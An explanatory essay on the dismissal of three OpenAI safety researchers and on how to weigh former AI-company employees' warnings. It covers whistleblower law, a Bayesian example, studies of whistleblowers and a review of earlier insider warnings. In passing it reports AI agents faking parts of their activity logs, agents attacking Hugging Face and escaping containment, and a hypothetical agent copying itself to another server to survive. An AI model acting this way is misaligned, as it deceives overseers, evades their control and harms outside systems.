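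OpenAI told the news agency AFP on 1 October that the three fired researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports. The researchers answered on 8 October with an open letter to the company's board and safety bodies. The next day OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once.

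| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What no outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; raising concerns had nothing to do with it | OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outsiders | What the investigation found |
| Contact with outside organisations | They handled information outside approved procedures | It was part of their work, and they coordinated it with board members and senior executives | What permission they had, and what they shared |
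| The Astra leak | It opened an inquiry, but has not publicly called any of the three the source | None of them was the source | Who the source was |
| Disappearing messages | Signal was not an approved service, but its use was not the sole reason | They are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley | What the deleted messages contained |
| The executive's inbox | Wang's access to it was not in itself a problem | OpenAI gave her repeated access as the reason; she opened one sensitive e-mail by mistake and reported it | How many messages she opened, and why |
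| Explanation given | It generally keeps individual staff matters private | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled | Whether internal records set out the breaches |

### Applying the test to OpenAI

The researchers would probably find it hardest to prove that they had made a protected report. Their jobs may well qualify under SB 53, since monitoring models is part of managing the risk that one escapes control. But they would need to show that they had warned of a specific catastrophic danger or a suspected breach of the law, not just argued for a better research policy. Their letter warned that "something truly catastrophic" could happen, but they wrote it after the dismissals, so it cannot have been the reason for them. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak purely for how he talked to METR, the dismissal could be lawful even if it was bad for safety.

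The three researchers would have little trouble proving that OpenAI knew about their concerns. Balesni had raised his in front of the chief scientist, and OpenAI wrote that it had appreciated the researchers' "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

The timing fits both accounts. The researchers had been raising concerns for months, and OpenAI dismissed them soon after a leak on the same subject. A real leak gives a company a plausible reason to investigate, and OpenAI questioned other staff too. Anyone honestly investigating that leak would also have looked first at people who objected to the new designs and knew outside researchers, because they had a motive and a contact. OpenAI could have dismissed its critics without setting out to, or it could just as well have used the leak as an opportunity to get rid of them.

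OpenAI has given broadly the same reason since 1 October, that the three mishandled sensitive information. The explanation is weakest for Wang. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. KJZZ reports that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the company's IT staff to remove it. According to the Journal, she first asked them to do so nearly a year before her dismissal. A spokeswoman then said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. The company may have objected to what Wang opened or how she used the access, but it has not said so.

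OpenAI also promised on 9 October to remain "extremely forgiving" of staff who make mistakes in good faith. Wang says she made such a mistake and reported it immediately. If her account is complete, her dismissal contradicts that promise. OpenAI's position implies that she left something out, and the company's e-mail logs would probably show whether she did.

The lack of a written explanation is weaker evidence against OpenAI. California employers generally don't have to give reasons for a dismissal, and a cautious lawyer might have advised the company to say as little as possible. But the accusation is hard for the researchers to rebut, because nobody has described the incident to them.

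Evidence about how OpenAI treated other staff is thin, and some of it supports the company. In their own letter, the researchers claim that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. There is no report that OpenAI dismissed anyone for signing it, so speaking out was evidently not enough to get someone fired. OpenAI also says that many of its researchers work with outside safety organisations. But Balesni and Korbak did more than sign a petition, so a more useful comparison would be with the other people questioned in the leak inquiry. If some of them had also used Signal to talk to outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference.

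Once messages have disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether anyone leaked a secret. In court, this would hurt whichever side had the burden of proof. A judge may also draw conclusions against someone who destroys messages once a dispute is likely, but people who turned on disappearing messages months earlier for ordinary security have a good defense.

OpenAI's request to see the phones may have been proper. California restricts employers' right to demand employees' personal messages, but makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Whether OpenAI's belief was reasonable depends on what first led it to suspect Greenblatt. He told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters.

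If the researchers proved that a protected report contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would need strong evidence to win. The evidence would have to show that it would also have dismissed a researcher who used Signal in the same way but never objected to the new designs. OpenAI has published nothing that would meet this standard, though it has had no legal reason to.

The public evidence is therefore not enough to establish either retaliation or misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited only a breach of trust and broken policies as its reasons. The researchers gave much more detail, but nobody has independently confirmed the most important parts, such as the claim that Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they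 deny leaking to The Information. Even if they did not leak, OpenAI could have had good reason to dismiss them for something else.

Politicians reacted before either side had given details. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said on the day of the first report that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They were in the minority and could not force him to answer, but Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

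No lawsuit by any of the three had become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about the strength of their case, because California generally allows three years to sue under section 1102.5, and a contract that requires arbitration could keep a claim out of public view.

### Aschenbrenner, Kim and Beiermeister

Three other employees of AI companies lost their jobs after raising concerns. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. He gave his account in a podcast interview, which Transformer summarised in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI, made his allegations in a California lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The third is Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI safety executive named in Tech Brew's (2026)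 account of a Wall Street Journal report. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* gives both sides of her case.

| Case | Employee's account | Company's account | What no outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI warned him for sending board members a memo on weak security, and later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal | He shared sensitive information with outsiders, and his concerns did not lead to his departure | What OpenAI told him, and what the shared document contained |
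| Kim, xAI, September 2025 | He repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, and it dismissed him before he could present the issues to its leaders | No court has yet ruled on xAI's reasons | Who knew about the presentation, and when xAI decided to dismiss him |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | She opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT; the accusation against her is "absolutely false" | She discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex | Who complained and when, and what investigators found |

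The most direct evidence of retaliation is an employer's own statement that it fired someone for raising a concern. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that "this is a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. If OpenAI said this, it admitted that the memo contributed to his dismissal. But OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure. The two sides disagree about the conversation, and someone at the company may have taken notes on it.

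Even with that admission, Aschenbrenner might have lost in court. He argued in his memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights, but in 2024 an employee in California would have had to connect that weakness to a suspected breach of the law.

OpenAI said the document Aschenbrenner had shared was sensitive because it contained a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that this timing was already public, since OpenAI had announced that it wanted to work out how to control such systems within four years. His reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a research target is not quite the same as an internal forecast.

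He also says a company lawyer asked whether he was loyal to OpenAI and what he had done during the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. If OpenAI dismissed him for disloyalty, the accusation of leaking was a pretext, but not for retaliating over his security memo.

Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reports that OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time for alleged leaking. Izmailov is not known to have sent the board a memo, so if he had shared material similar to the first researcher's, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI punished the leaking and not the warning. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what either man had leaked. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports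 that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, as was also the case in 2026.

The timing Kim alleges would help his case if he can prove that whoever dismissed him knew about the presentation. Section 1102.5 covers a dismissal meant to prevent a report as well as one that follows it. He must still show that he suspected a breach of the law, because xAI dismissed him months before SB 53 took effect. Supervisors may also have had complaints about his work that he does not mention. A lawsuit begins with one side's allegations, and xAI does not have to produce evidence for its reasons until later.

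OpenAI's accusation against Beiermeister concerns her treatment of a colleague and has no obvious connection to safety. A company has to take a discrimination complaint seriously, even when the accused is a prominent critic of a product. Retaliation is less likely if the colleague complained before Beiermeister opposed the product, but a complaint that surfaced only afterwards would deserve closer scrutiny. Proof that she was innocent would not settle the question, because OpenAI might have believed the complaint. A retaliation claim would also require a protected report, and objecting to a lawful product is probably not one.

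### Why the public rarely learns the answer

Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal. A colleague who complained may need privacy, and a full explanation could reveal the confidential information that was mishandled. A company that publicly calls a former employee a leaker also risks a defamation suit, and its lawyers will want to avoid statements that could be used against it in court.

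When a company won't respond to an employee's detailed story, readers may believe it merely because it is the only one they have heard. The company can also damage the employee's reputation with a phrase such as "breach of trust", which is too vague to disprove. OpenAI is silent about the people who investigated its own agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, takes the dismissals as a sign that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

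California lets former employees obtain a copy of their personnel file, usually within 30 days of asking, and dismissed employees could publish the parts that contain no company secrets. The file might be of limited use, though, because a company can often keep an investigation confidential if its lawyers ran it. The employees could also give OpenAI written permission to state its reasons for dismissing them, after which it could no longer cite their privacy as a reason to refuse.

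A few documents would settle most of the dispute over the three researchers:

- The record that opened the leak inquiry would show when it began, whom OpenAI suspected and why.
- The rules on outside contact and messaging apps that applied in the summer of 2026 would show whether they were as clear as OpenAI says.
- Balesni's authorisation to talk to Greenblatt would show what he was allowed to share.
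- Logs of the executive's inbox, together with Wang's request to remove her access, would confirm or contradict her account.
- Messages among the people who decided on the dismissals would show whether they discussed the researchers' objections to the new designs.
- The files on other staff whom investigators questioned would show whether OpenAI punished similar conduct in the same way.

OpenAI could show these privately to an independent reviewer, who could then report whether they supported the company's reasons without revealing names or technical details. Otherwise, someone with legal powers would have to demand the documents. In a lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant records, some of which may become public at trial. Kim's case against xAI is the most likely of these disputes to make internal messages public, unless the parties settle or a judge sends it to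 arbitration.

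## How to weigh the word of a former employee

Even a court ruling that a company fired an employee in retaliation would not show that the employee's warning was right, so outsiders have to judge the warning separately. People often dismiss such warnings by calling the author a "disgruntled former employee", which mixes a bad inference with a reasonable one.

### What a grudge can show

A former employee's resentment of the company does not show that her claims are false, since resentful people often tell the truth. If motive alone were enough to reject a claim, the company's denial would have to be rejected too, because the executives who issue it own shares and may be protecting their jobs.

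Resentful people may make false accusations more often than contented people do, and if so, their accusations deserve less trust. This matters only when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Suppose an engineer who reported a skipped safety test has since left the company. Her feelings are irrelevant if she points out that the company's published results leave out a test it had promised, because anyone can check that. But listeners have to decide whether to trust her if she says she heard her manager cancel the test.

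### An example with invented numbers

How much a grudge should lower that trust depends on how it changes the rates of true and false accusations. Suppose a former employee alleges a serious safety failure at an AI company, and a well-informed outsider would have put the chance of such a failure at 30% before hearing her. If the failure happened, there is a 5% chance that a former employee makes this allegation, since most people stay silent. If it did not happen, the chance is 1%.

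Imagine 1,000 companies in this position. The failure happened at 300 of them, and 5% of those, or 15, face a true allegation. It did not happen at the other 700, and 1% of those, or 7, face a false one. So 15 of the 22 allegations are true, which is 68%. The general rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. The odds before the allegation were 30 to 70. Multiplying them by 5 gives 150 to 70, which is again a probability of 68%.

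Now suppose the outsider learns that the accuser has a grudge.

| The accuser | True allegations | False allegations | Chance that the allegation is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no known grudge | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Has a grudge that raises only the false-allegation rate, to 3% | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| Has a grudge that also raises the true-allegation rate, to 10% | 30 | 21 | 59% |

If a grudge makes a former employee more likely to make false allegations but no more likely to make true ones, she becomes much less credible. But her allegation still raises the outsider's estimate of the probability of a failure from 30% to 42%, so it is evidence of one. It would be worthless only if embittered former employees accused innocent companies as readily as guilty ones.

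Anger can also bring out true allegations. An employee with a good salary and unvested shares has strong reasons to keep quiet about a real failure, and being fired removes many of them. If a grudge tripled both rates, the chance would go back to 68%, and her anger would make no difference. Nobody has measured these rates at AI companies, so someone who dismisses a warning because its author is angry is assuming that anger produces mostly false allegations.

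A document can matter more than the accuser's grudge. Suppose she produces an internal message that is six times as likely to turn up if the failure happened as if it did not. That raises the 42% to 81%. But the calculation assumes that the message is independent of her motive. If she searched thousands of messages for the one that looked worst, she might have found something nearly as bad at an innocent company. If the message were therefore only twice as likely to turn up when the failure happened, it would raise the 42% only to 59%.

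The outsider's initial estimate also matters, so unlikely claims need much better evidence. If the outsider had thought the failure only 5% likely, an embittered accuser's word would raise that to 8%, and the stronger message would raise it to about 34%.

The right response to an allegation also depends on the harm a mistake would cause. If there is a 42% chance that a failure happened, a journalist should not report it as fact, but a board of directors would be reckless to ignore the possibility.

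The outsider also needs some evidence of the grudge besides the company's word. If the company would call any accuser disgruntled, its saying so is not evidence that this one is.

### Reasons for caution

Some former employees stand to gain from an accusation. A person who sues for wrongful dismissal, as Devin Kim has sued xAI, may win damages if a court believes him. But a lawsuit, unlike an interview, also lets the company demand his records and question him under oath. A former employee with a book contract doesn't face those checks, and a dramatic story sells better.

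A new job can also create a motive. Someone who joins a competitor benefits if customers lose confidence in the old employer, and someone who joins a campaign group may need to show that the danger is urgent. These interests affect only some claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, published a paper that June on the path from GPT-4 to superintelligence, as Platformer noted. He later founded an investment fund that bets on AI. His forecasts could attract investors, so they deserve careful examination, but the fund has little bearing on his claim that OpenAI's security was weak.

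Even an honest former employee may have outdated information. AI companies change their models and procedures within months, so someone who left a year ago may describe a fault that her old colleagues have since fixed. She may also have known only part of the company's work while she was there. An engineer may know that her own team didn't run a test, for example, but not that another team ran a better one.

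### Reasons not to dismiss the claim

An insider's main advantage is access. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in a study of corporate fraud that employees learn about misconduct through their ordinary work, while investors and regulators have to look for it. The same applies when an AI model misbehaves.

Speaking out is also risky, and a false accusation is at least as risky for the accuser as a true one. She can expect the company to look for evidence against her. This discourages people from making false claims, though less so if they have already lost their jobs.

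A former employee's grievance may come from the company's response to their report, in which case it cannot have motivated the report. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli argue that retaliation depends on the balance of power between the two sides, and that managers are more likely to retaliate when a disclosure threatens the organisation and the whistleblower has little support inside it. If they are right, retaliation does not suggest that a warning was false, and may even be slight evidence that it was serious.

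Dates can help show whether a grievance motivated a former employee's allegation. If an engineer sent a written warning in March and first quarreled with the company in April, the quarrel does not explain the warning. If the allegation appears nowhere in her e-mails until after her dismissal, revenge is a more plausible explanation, although she may have raised the concern earlier in conversation.

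### Research on motives and accuracy

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first revealed it. Management or the board revealed 64. Of the other 152, employees revealed 26 (17%), more than the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%) or auditors (about 10%).

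In 37% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Among those whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. One of them, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't." These are partly the whistleblowers' own accounts. Several also had to leave their industry or their town.

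The named whistleblowers had mixed motives. About 35% may have wanted to avoid legal liability for the fraud. One of them, a vice president of HealthSouth, went to prison for his part in it. In 29% of these cases the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired the person for speaking up internally or the person had spoken up to avenge an unfair dismissal. They listed vengeance as a possible benefit for three people.

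One of the three was a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy. He tried to profit by betting against its shares, but stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to an investor betting that the shares would fall, a law firm and a newspaper, but got only a small consulting contract. His motives would have made it easy to label him "disgruntled". Yet the case against Dynegy was strong enough to pass the study's tests for excluding weak lawsuits, which included a minimum settlement of $3 million.

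This shows that a vengeful or greedy person can expose something real, but not how often such people are right. Dyck and colleagues removed weak cases before looking at who had revealed the rest, which excluded most false accusations. The remaining cases were still only alleged frauds, because nearly all were settled without an admission of wrongdoing.

The study's best evidence on the effect of self-interest comes from healthcare. Much of the industry's revenue comes from the government, so employees who reveal fraud can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. If rewards encouraged false accusations, a larger share of healthcare lawsuits should have been weak, but the share was smaller. The study's filters for weak lawsuits removed 13 of 30 (43%) in healthcare and 272 of 471 (58%) in other industries.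 However, these were shareholders' lawsuits, which are only a rough guide to how often employees made false accusations, and the healthcare sample was small.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases with whistleblowers ended in higher fines and longer prison sentences. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, an earlier version of the study covered 1,133 companies that faced enforcement between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which had at least one whistleblower complaint. Compliance Week reported that in this earlier version, whistleblowers' help raised penalties by 30% and nearly doubled prison sentences.

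The two versions differ on speed. The earlier one found that whistleblowers lengthened investigation and enforcement by ten months on average, according to JD Supra, perhaps because they gave officials more to investigate. The published one found that regulators began proceedings sooner. Both findings could be true, since a case can start sooner and still take longer.

Regulators evidently found these whistleblowers useful, although whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward when the fraud is worse. The study cannot measure how often whistleblowers are wrong, because every company in it had already faced enforcement.

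*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a review of 26 samples covering 18,781 people, found that the factors linked to an intention to report differ from those linked to actual reporting. Surveys that ask people what they would do in an imaginary case are therefore a poor guide to the motives of someone who has reported. Fischer et al. (2024) cite studies in which people reported more often when the wrongdoing was more severe, when they could earn money by reporting and when their workplace approved of reporting. If severity has the same effect at AI companies, a grave failure is more likely than a minor one to lead to a true allegation.

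None of this research provides the rates used in the invented example. It gives us reason to check a resentful insider's claim, but not to believe it without checking.

### Unfair disbelief

Listeners can also give a speaker less credibility than she deserves because they are prejudiced, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) calls "testimonial injustice." She takes an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, and the dead man's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He wrongs her as someone capable of knowing things, and he harms himself by missing the truth about his son.

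Fricker allows listeners to use generalisations, because people have to judge strangers quickly and an accurate stereotype can be a proper guide. The belief that people with grudges sometimes exaggerate is probably accurate, so a listener with good evidence that the engineer holds a grudge can trust her a little less without doing her an injustice. But it would be unjust to assume that all former employees with complaints are liars, or to find a woman's anger less believable than a man's.

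Fricker also distinguishes systematic injustice from incidental injustice. Prejudice about race or sex can affect every part of a person's life, whereas prejudice against people who have left a company affects her mainly when she talks about that company. A former employee can face both kinds of prejudice. *Whistleblowing as Disclosure Injustice* (Kenny and Batishcheva, 2025) examines how gender can make it unfairly harder for some whistleblowers to be heard.

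Some philosophers think Fricker's emphasis on prejudice is too narrow. They argue that people can wrong a speaker without being prejudiced, by interfering with her ability to pass on what she knows. On this view, a company would wrong a whistleblower by spreading a false story about her, even if the listeners had no bias.

Listeners can also believe someone too much, which Fricker calls a credibility excess. They may do this when a researcher from a famous AI laboratory speaks about economics or biological weapons, subjects on which her job gave her no special knowledge.

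Kate Kenny, a professor at the University of Galway who studies how organisations discredit whistleblowers, and her colleagues interviewed 22 whistleblowers in the United States and Europe. They found that organisations often presented whistleblowers as mentally unstable. The process is partly circular, because isolation, legal threats and losing a job make people anxious and sleepless, and the organisation can then point to their distress as a reason not to believe them.

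One person in that study, a risk executive at a British bank, had warned his board about dangerous lending. After he lost his job and complained, the bank asked its own auditor to investigate. The inquiry was supposed to examine his warnings, but he said it focused on his personality and described him as unreasonable and overly emotional. Other interviewees hid their anger because they feared people would take it as a sign of madness. A listener therefore learns little from how calm a whistleblower seems.

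This research relies on whistleblowers' accounts, and Kenny's team found many of its interviewees through support networks and through one another. It shows how organizations discredit whistleblowers but can't show how often this happens or how many of those whistleblowers were right. *How institutions gaslight whistleblowers* (Retraction Watch, 2018), an interview with a researcher, describes a similar pattern, in which research institutions find "no evidence" of misconduct and conclude that the person who reported it is unstable and underperforming. The researcher acknowledged that her account still needed empirical testing.

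A personal attack on a whistleblower can also draw more attention to the original claim. Kenny and Gaffney call this "reprisal reversal" and traced it through three weeks of media coverage of one case. Racial prejudice played a part in the retaliation, and anti-racism helped the whistleblower's allies resist it.

### What AI companies have said about their critics

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI company publicly calling a whistleblower a "disgruntled former employee". The closest statements are milder or concern conduct instead of motive. For example, OpenAI said that the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 had committed a "breach of trust". Companies may say harsher things to reporters in private, but that would leave little evidence.

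Anthropic's reply to Mrinank Sharma is one of the mild cases. After his resignation letter of February 2026, the company told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for his work, and noted that he was not its head of safety and had not been in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction was fair, because Sharma led one research team and readers might have assumed that he knew about all of the company's safety work. But it did not address what he had written.

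Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not describe an occasion when this happened. This left Anthropic with little to answer, because a company cannot use records to refute a charge that is not about a specific event.

### A checklist

The same seven questions apply to any former employee's account, whatever the company calls its author.

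| What to check | The claim deserves more weight if | The claim deserves less weight if |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | She worked on the system or attended the meeting | She heard about it later, or left before it happened |
| Specificity | She gives dates, systems and decisions that others could check | Her warning would fit almost any company |
| Documents | She has complete records from the time, which others can authenticate | She offers selected extracts, or has no records of something that must have left some |
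| Independent corroboration | Someone who learned of it separately confirms it | Her supporters are repeating what she told them |
| Consistency over time | The main points match what she reported before any dispute | The main points grow as a trial or a book approaches |
| Gain or loss from speaking | She gave up money or took a legal risk | She profits if people believe this particular claim |
| The company's response to the substance | The company avoids a question it could easily answer | The company produces records that contradict her |

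Documents and independent corroboration deserve the most weight, because they can support a former employee's claim even if she is dishonest. What she gained or lost by speaking out deserves the least, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

People can interpret a vague warning in different ways. When the Right to Warn letter appeared in 2024, Platformer predicted that it would work as a Rorschach test, reassuring people who already feared AI that insiders took the risks seriously and striking sceptics as more alarm without evidence. In terms of the example, a letter that changes nobody's mind has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The signatories' confidentiality agreements do not make up for the lack of detail, because staff bound by them would have been vague whether or not they knew of something serious.

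Corroboration often supports only part of a claim. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic with a warning in September 2026, put the catastrophe that AI developers feared at the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that he and others worried about this, and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hubinger knew his colleagues firsthand and had a reason not to embarrass his employer, so his reply is good evidence that some staff hold this fear. It does not confirm Coxon's date, because the next decade runs well beyond 2030. It also does not show that the fear is justified, which depends on arguments about AI that outsiders can examine.

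The company's response is most informative when it could easily answer the accusation. If the engineer says that nobody ran a particular test on a particular model, the company can show the test record to a regulator or an outside evaluator without publishing any secrets, so refusing to show it to anyone would count against the company. But the company would have a good reason to keep the model's design private whether or not she was right, so refusing to publish it would not count against the company.

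### Blake Lemoine and the chatbot

A witness can do well on most of the checklist and still draw a conclusion that the evidence does not support, as Google engineer Blake Lemoine did. In June 2022 he told The Washington Post that LaMDA, a chatbot Google was developing, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. Google put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

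Lemoine had direct access to LaMDA because his work included testing whether it would produce hate speech. His claim was specific, he stuck to it, and he lost his job over it. He also published a long transcript in which the chatbot described itself as a person and said it was afraid of being switched off. He had joined several conversations together and edited some of his own questions, but he said he had not changed LaMDA's answers, and no one seriously disputed that the chatbot had produced them.

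The dispute was over what the answers meant. LaMDA had learned to imitate human writing and conversation, in which people often describe their feelings and their fear of death. A system trained this way could produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. LaMDA was almost as likely to give these answers if Lemoine was wrong as if he was right, so the transcript should barely have changed anyone's view.

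Lemoine's questions also influenced the answers. He told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed. When the Post's reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot she seemed to want. That explanation equally undermines his own transcript, since LaMDA may have been acting the way he seemed to want.

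Google did respond to the substance of Lemoine's concerns, saying that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed them and found that the evidence did not support them. It said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that, as far as it knew, none had made similar claims. Google also pointed out that Lemoine was a software engineer, not an ethicist. That remark was about Lemoine himself and added little, because ethicists have no agreed test for sentience either.

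A listener can avoid Lemoine's mistake by asking an insider to separate what she observed from what she thinks it means. If a former employee says that an AI agent copied itself to another server, her access makes her a valuable witness, and the company's logs can confirm or refute her claim. If she adds that the agent did so because it wanted to survive, that is her interpretation, and outside researchers with the logs can judge it as well as she can.

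## How earlier insiders' warnings have held up

Staff at AI companies have been warning the public since at least 2024, so outsiders can now compare some of their warnings with what happened next. Most of the warnings combine claims about what a company did, judgements about its safety culture, and forecasts.

Only insiders' claims about conduct can be confirmed or refuted soon, because someone usually has a record of what happened. Judgements about culture summarize many decisions, which honest colleagues can interpret differently. Later events may make these judgements more or less plausible but seldom settle them. Many forecasts don't specify a date, and those that do can't be checked until then.

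### Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

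The complaint about computing power has held up well. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Soon after Leike left, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got it. William Saunders, a former member of the team, later told the US Senate that the team's leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. OpenAI could argue that it still had three years to keep the promise, but it dissolved the team the month Leike left.

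Leike's judgement about OpenAI's priorities is harder to assess, and at least one senior colleague disagreed with it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left in August 2024, wrote that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for safety research and that the company's leaders had been committed to that research. Both men went to Anthropic, so joining a competitor doesn't explain why they disagreed.

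The 2026 incidents only partly fit Leike's warning. OpenAI resumed a test in July after an incomplete repair, which suggests it put speed ahead of caution. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rush to sell products is not an obvious explanation.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He said he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. That forecast concerns a period that has not clearly begun. The company's failures in 2026 make it more plausible, though its decision to pause training counts somewhat against it.

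His most specific allegation turned out to be right. He said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that some employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the tests, but later told The New York Times that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

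In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term safety of AGI had left. The claim is plausible, since Fortune named ten people who had left, including Leike, but OpenAI did not publish a count to confirm it. The number of departures also does not show why people left, and one of the ten, Schulman, had denied leaving over safety.

### William Saunders and Miles Brundage

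Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*, a list of insiders who went public. He testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. In his written statement, he claimed that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

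Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board had also complained of weak security, which gives Saunders's claim some support from a second insider. But the two men worked on the same team, and neither published records of who could reach the models. OpenAI had no witness at the hearing. Its access logs from 2023 would show whether hundreds of people could reach the models, as Saunders said.

Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This was accurate, but OpenAI had already published the finding and Saunders had left the company seven months earlier, so his testimony added no independent evidence.

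He predicted that developers would need new methods for systems that could manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour. That problem now exists, since OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs by the summer of 2026. He also said that AGI could plausibly exist within as little as three years, which would be September 2027. If AGI does not exist by then, he will not clearly have been wrong, because he called it plausible rather than likely.

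Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither the world nor any leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready. He did not accuse the company of misconduct, and he thought its leaders would mostly agree with him. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his research elsewhere.

Brundage's judgement about the companies has held up. In 2026 several developers failed to contain agents that were weaker than the systems he had in mind, and OpenAI had to stop training its best models while it improved its safeguards. However, his claim was modest. He treated whether companies would be ready in time as a separate question, which remains open.

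Brundage has since changed his mind about one of OpenAI's main methods, "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and learning from the problems that appear. In October 2026 he wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea, because it had given companies licence to release products with flaws they already knew about. In a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the method "a massive success" and said that if AI was now too dangerous to scale much further, people had learned this through iterative deployment. This is a fair defence of releasing systems to find unexpected problems, but it doesn't address Brundage's complaint about known flaws.

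### The departures of February 2026

In his letter of 9 February, Mrinank Sharma wrote of constant pressure at Anthropic to set aside what matters most. He gave no examples, so his warning is almost impossible to check, and it will probably stay that way unless he or a colleague describes what happened.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, gave a much more specific warning when she resigned the same week in a New York Times article about the company's plan to show ads in ChatGPT. She argued that users had told the chatbot things they would not tell anyone else, and compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Tech Brew reports that Hitzig expected the company to break such promises because advertising would give it strong reasons to do so.

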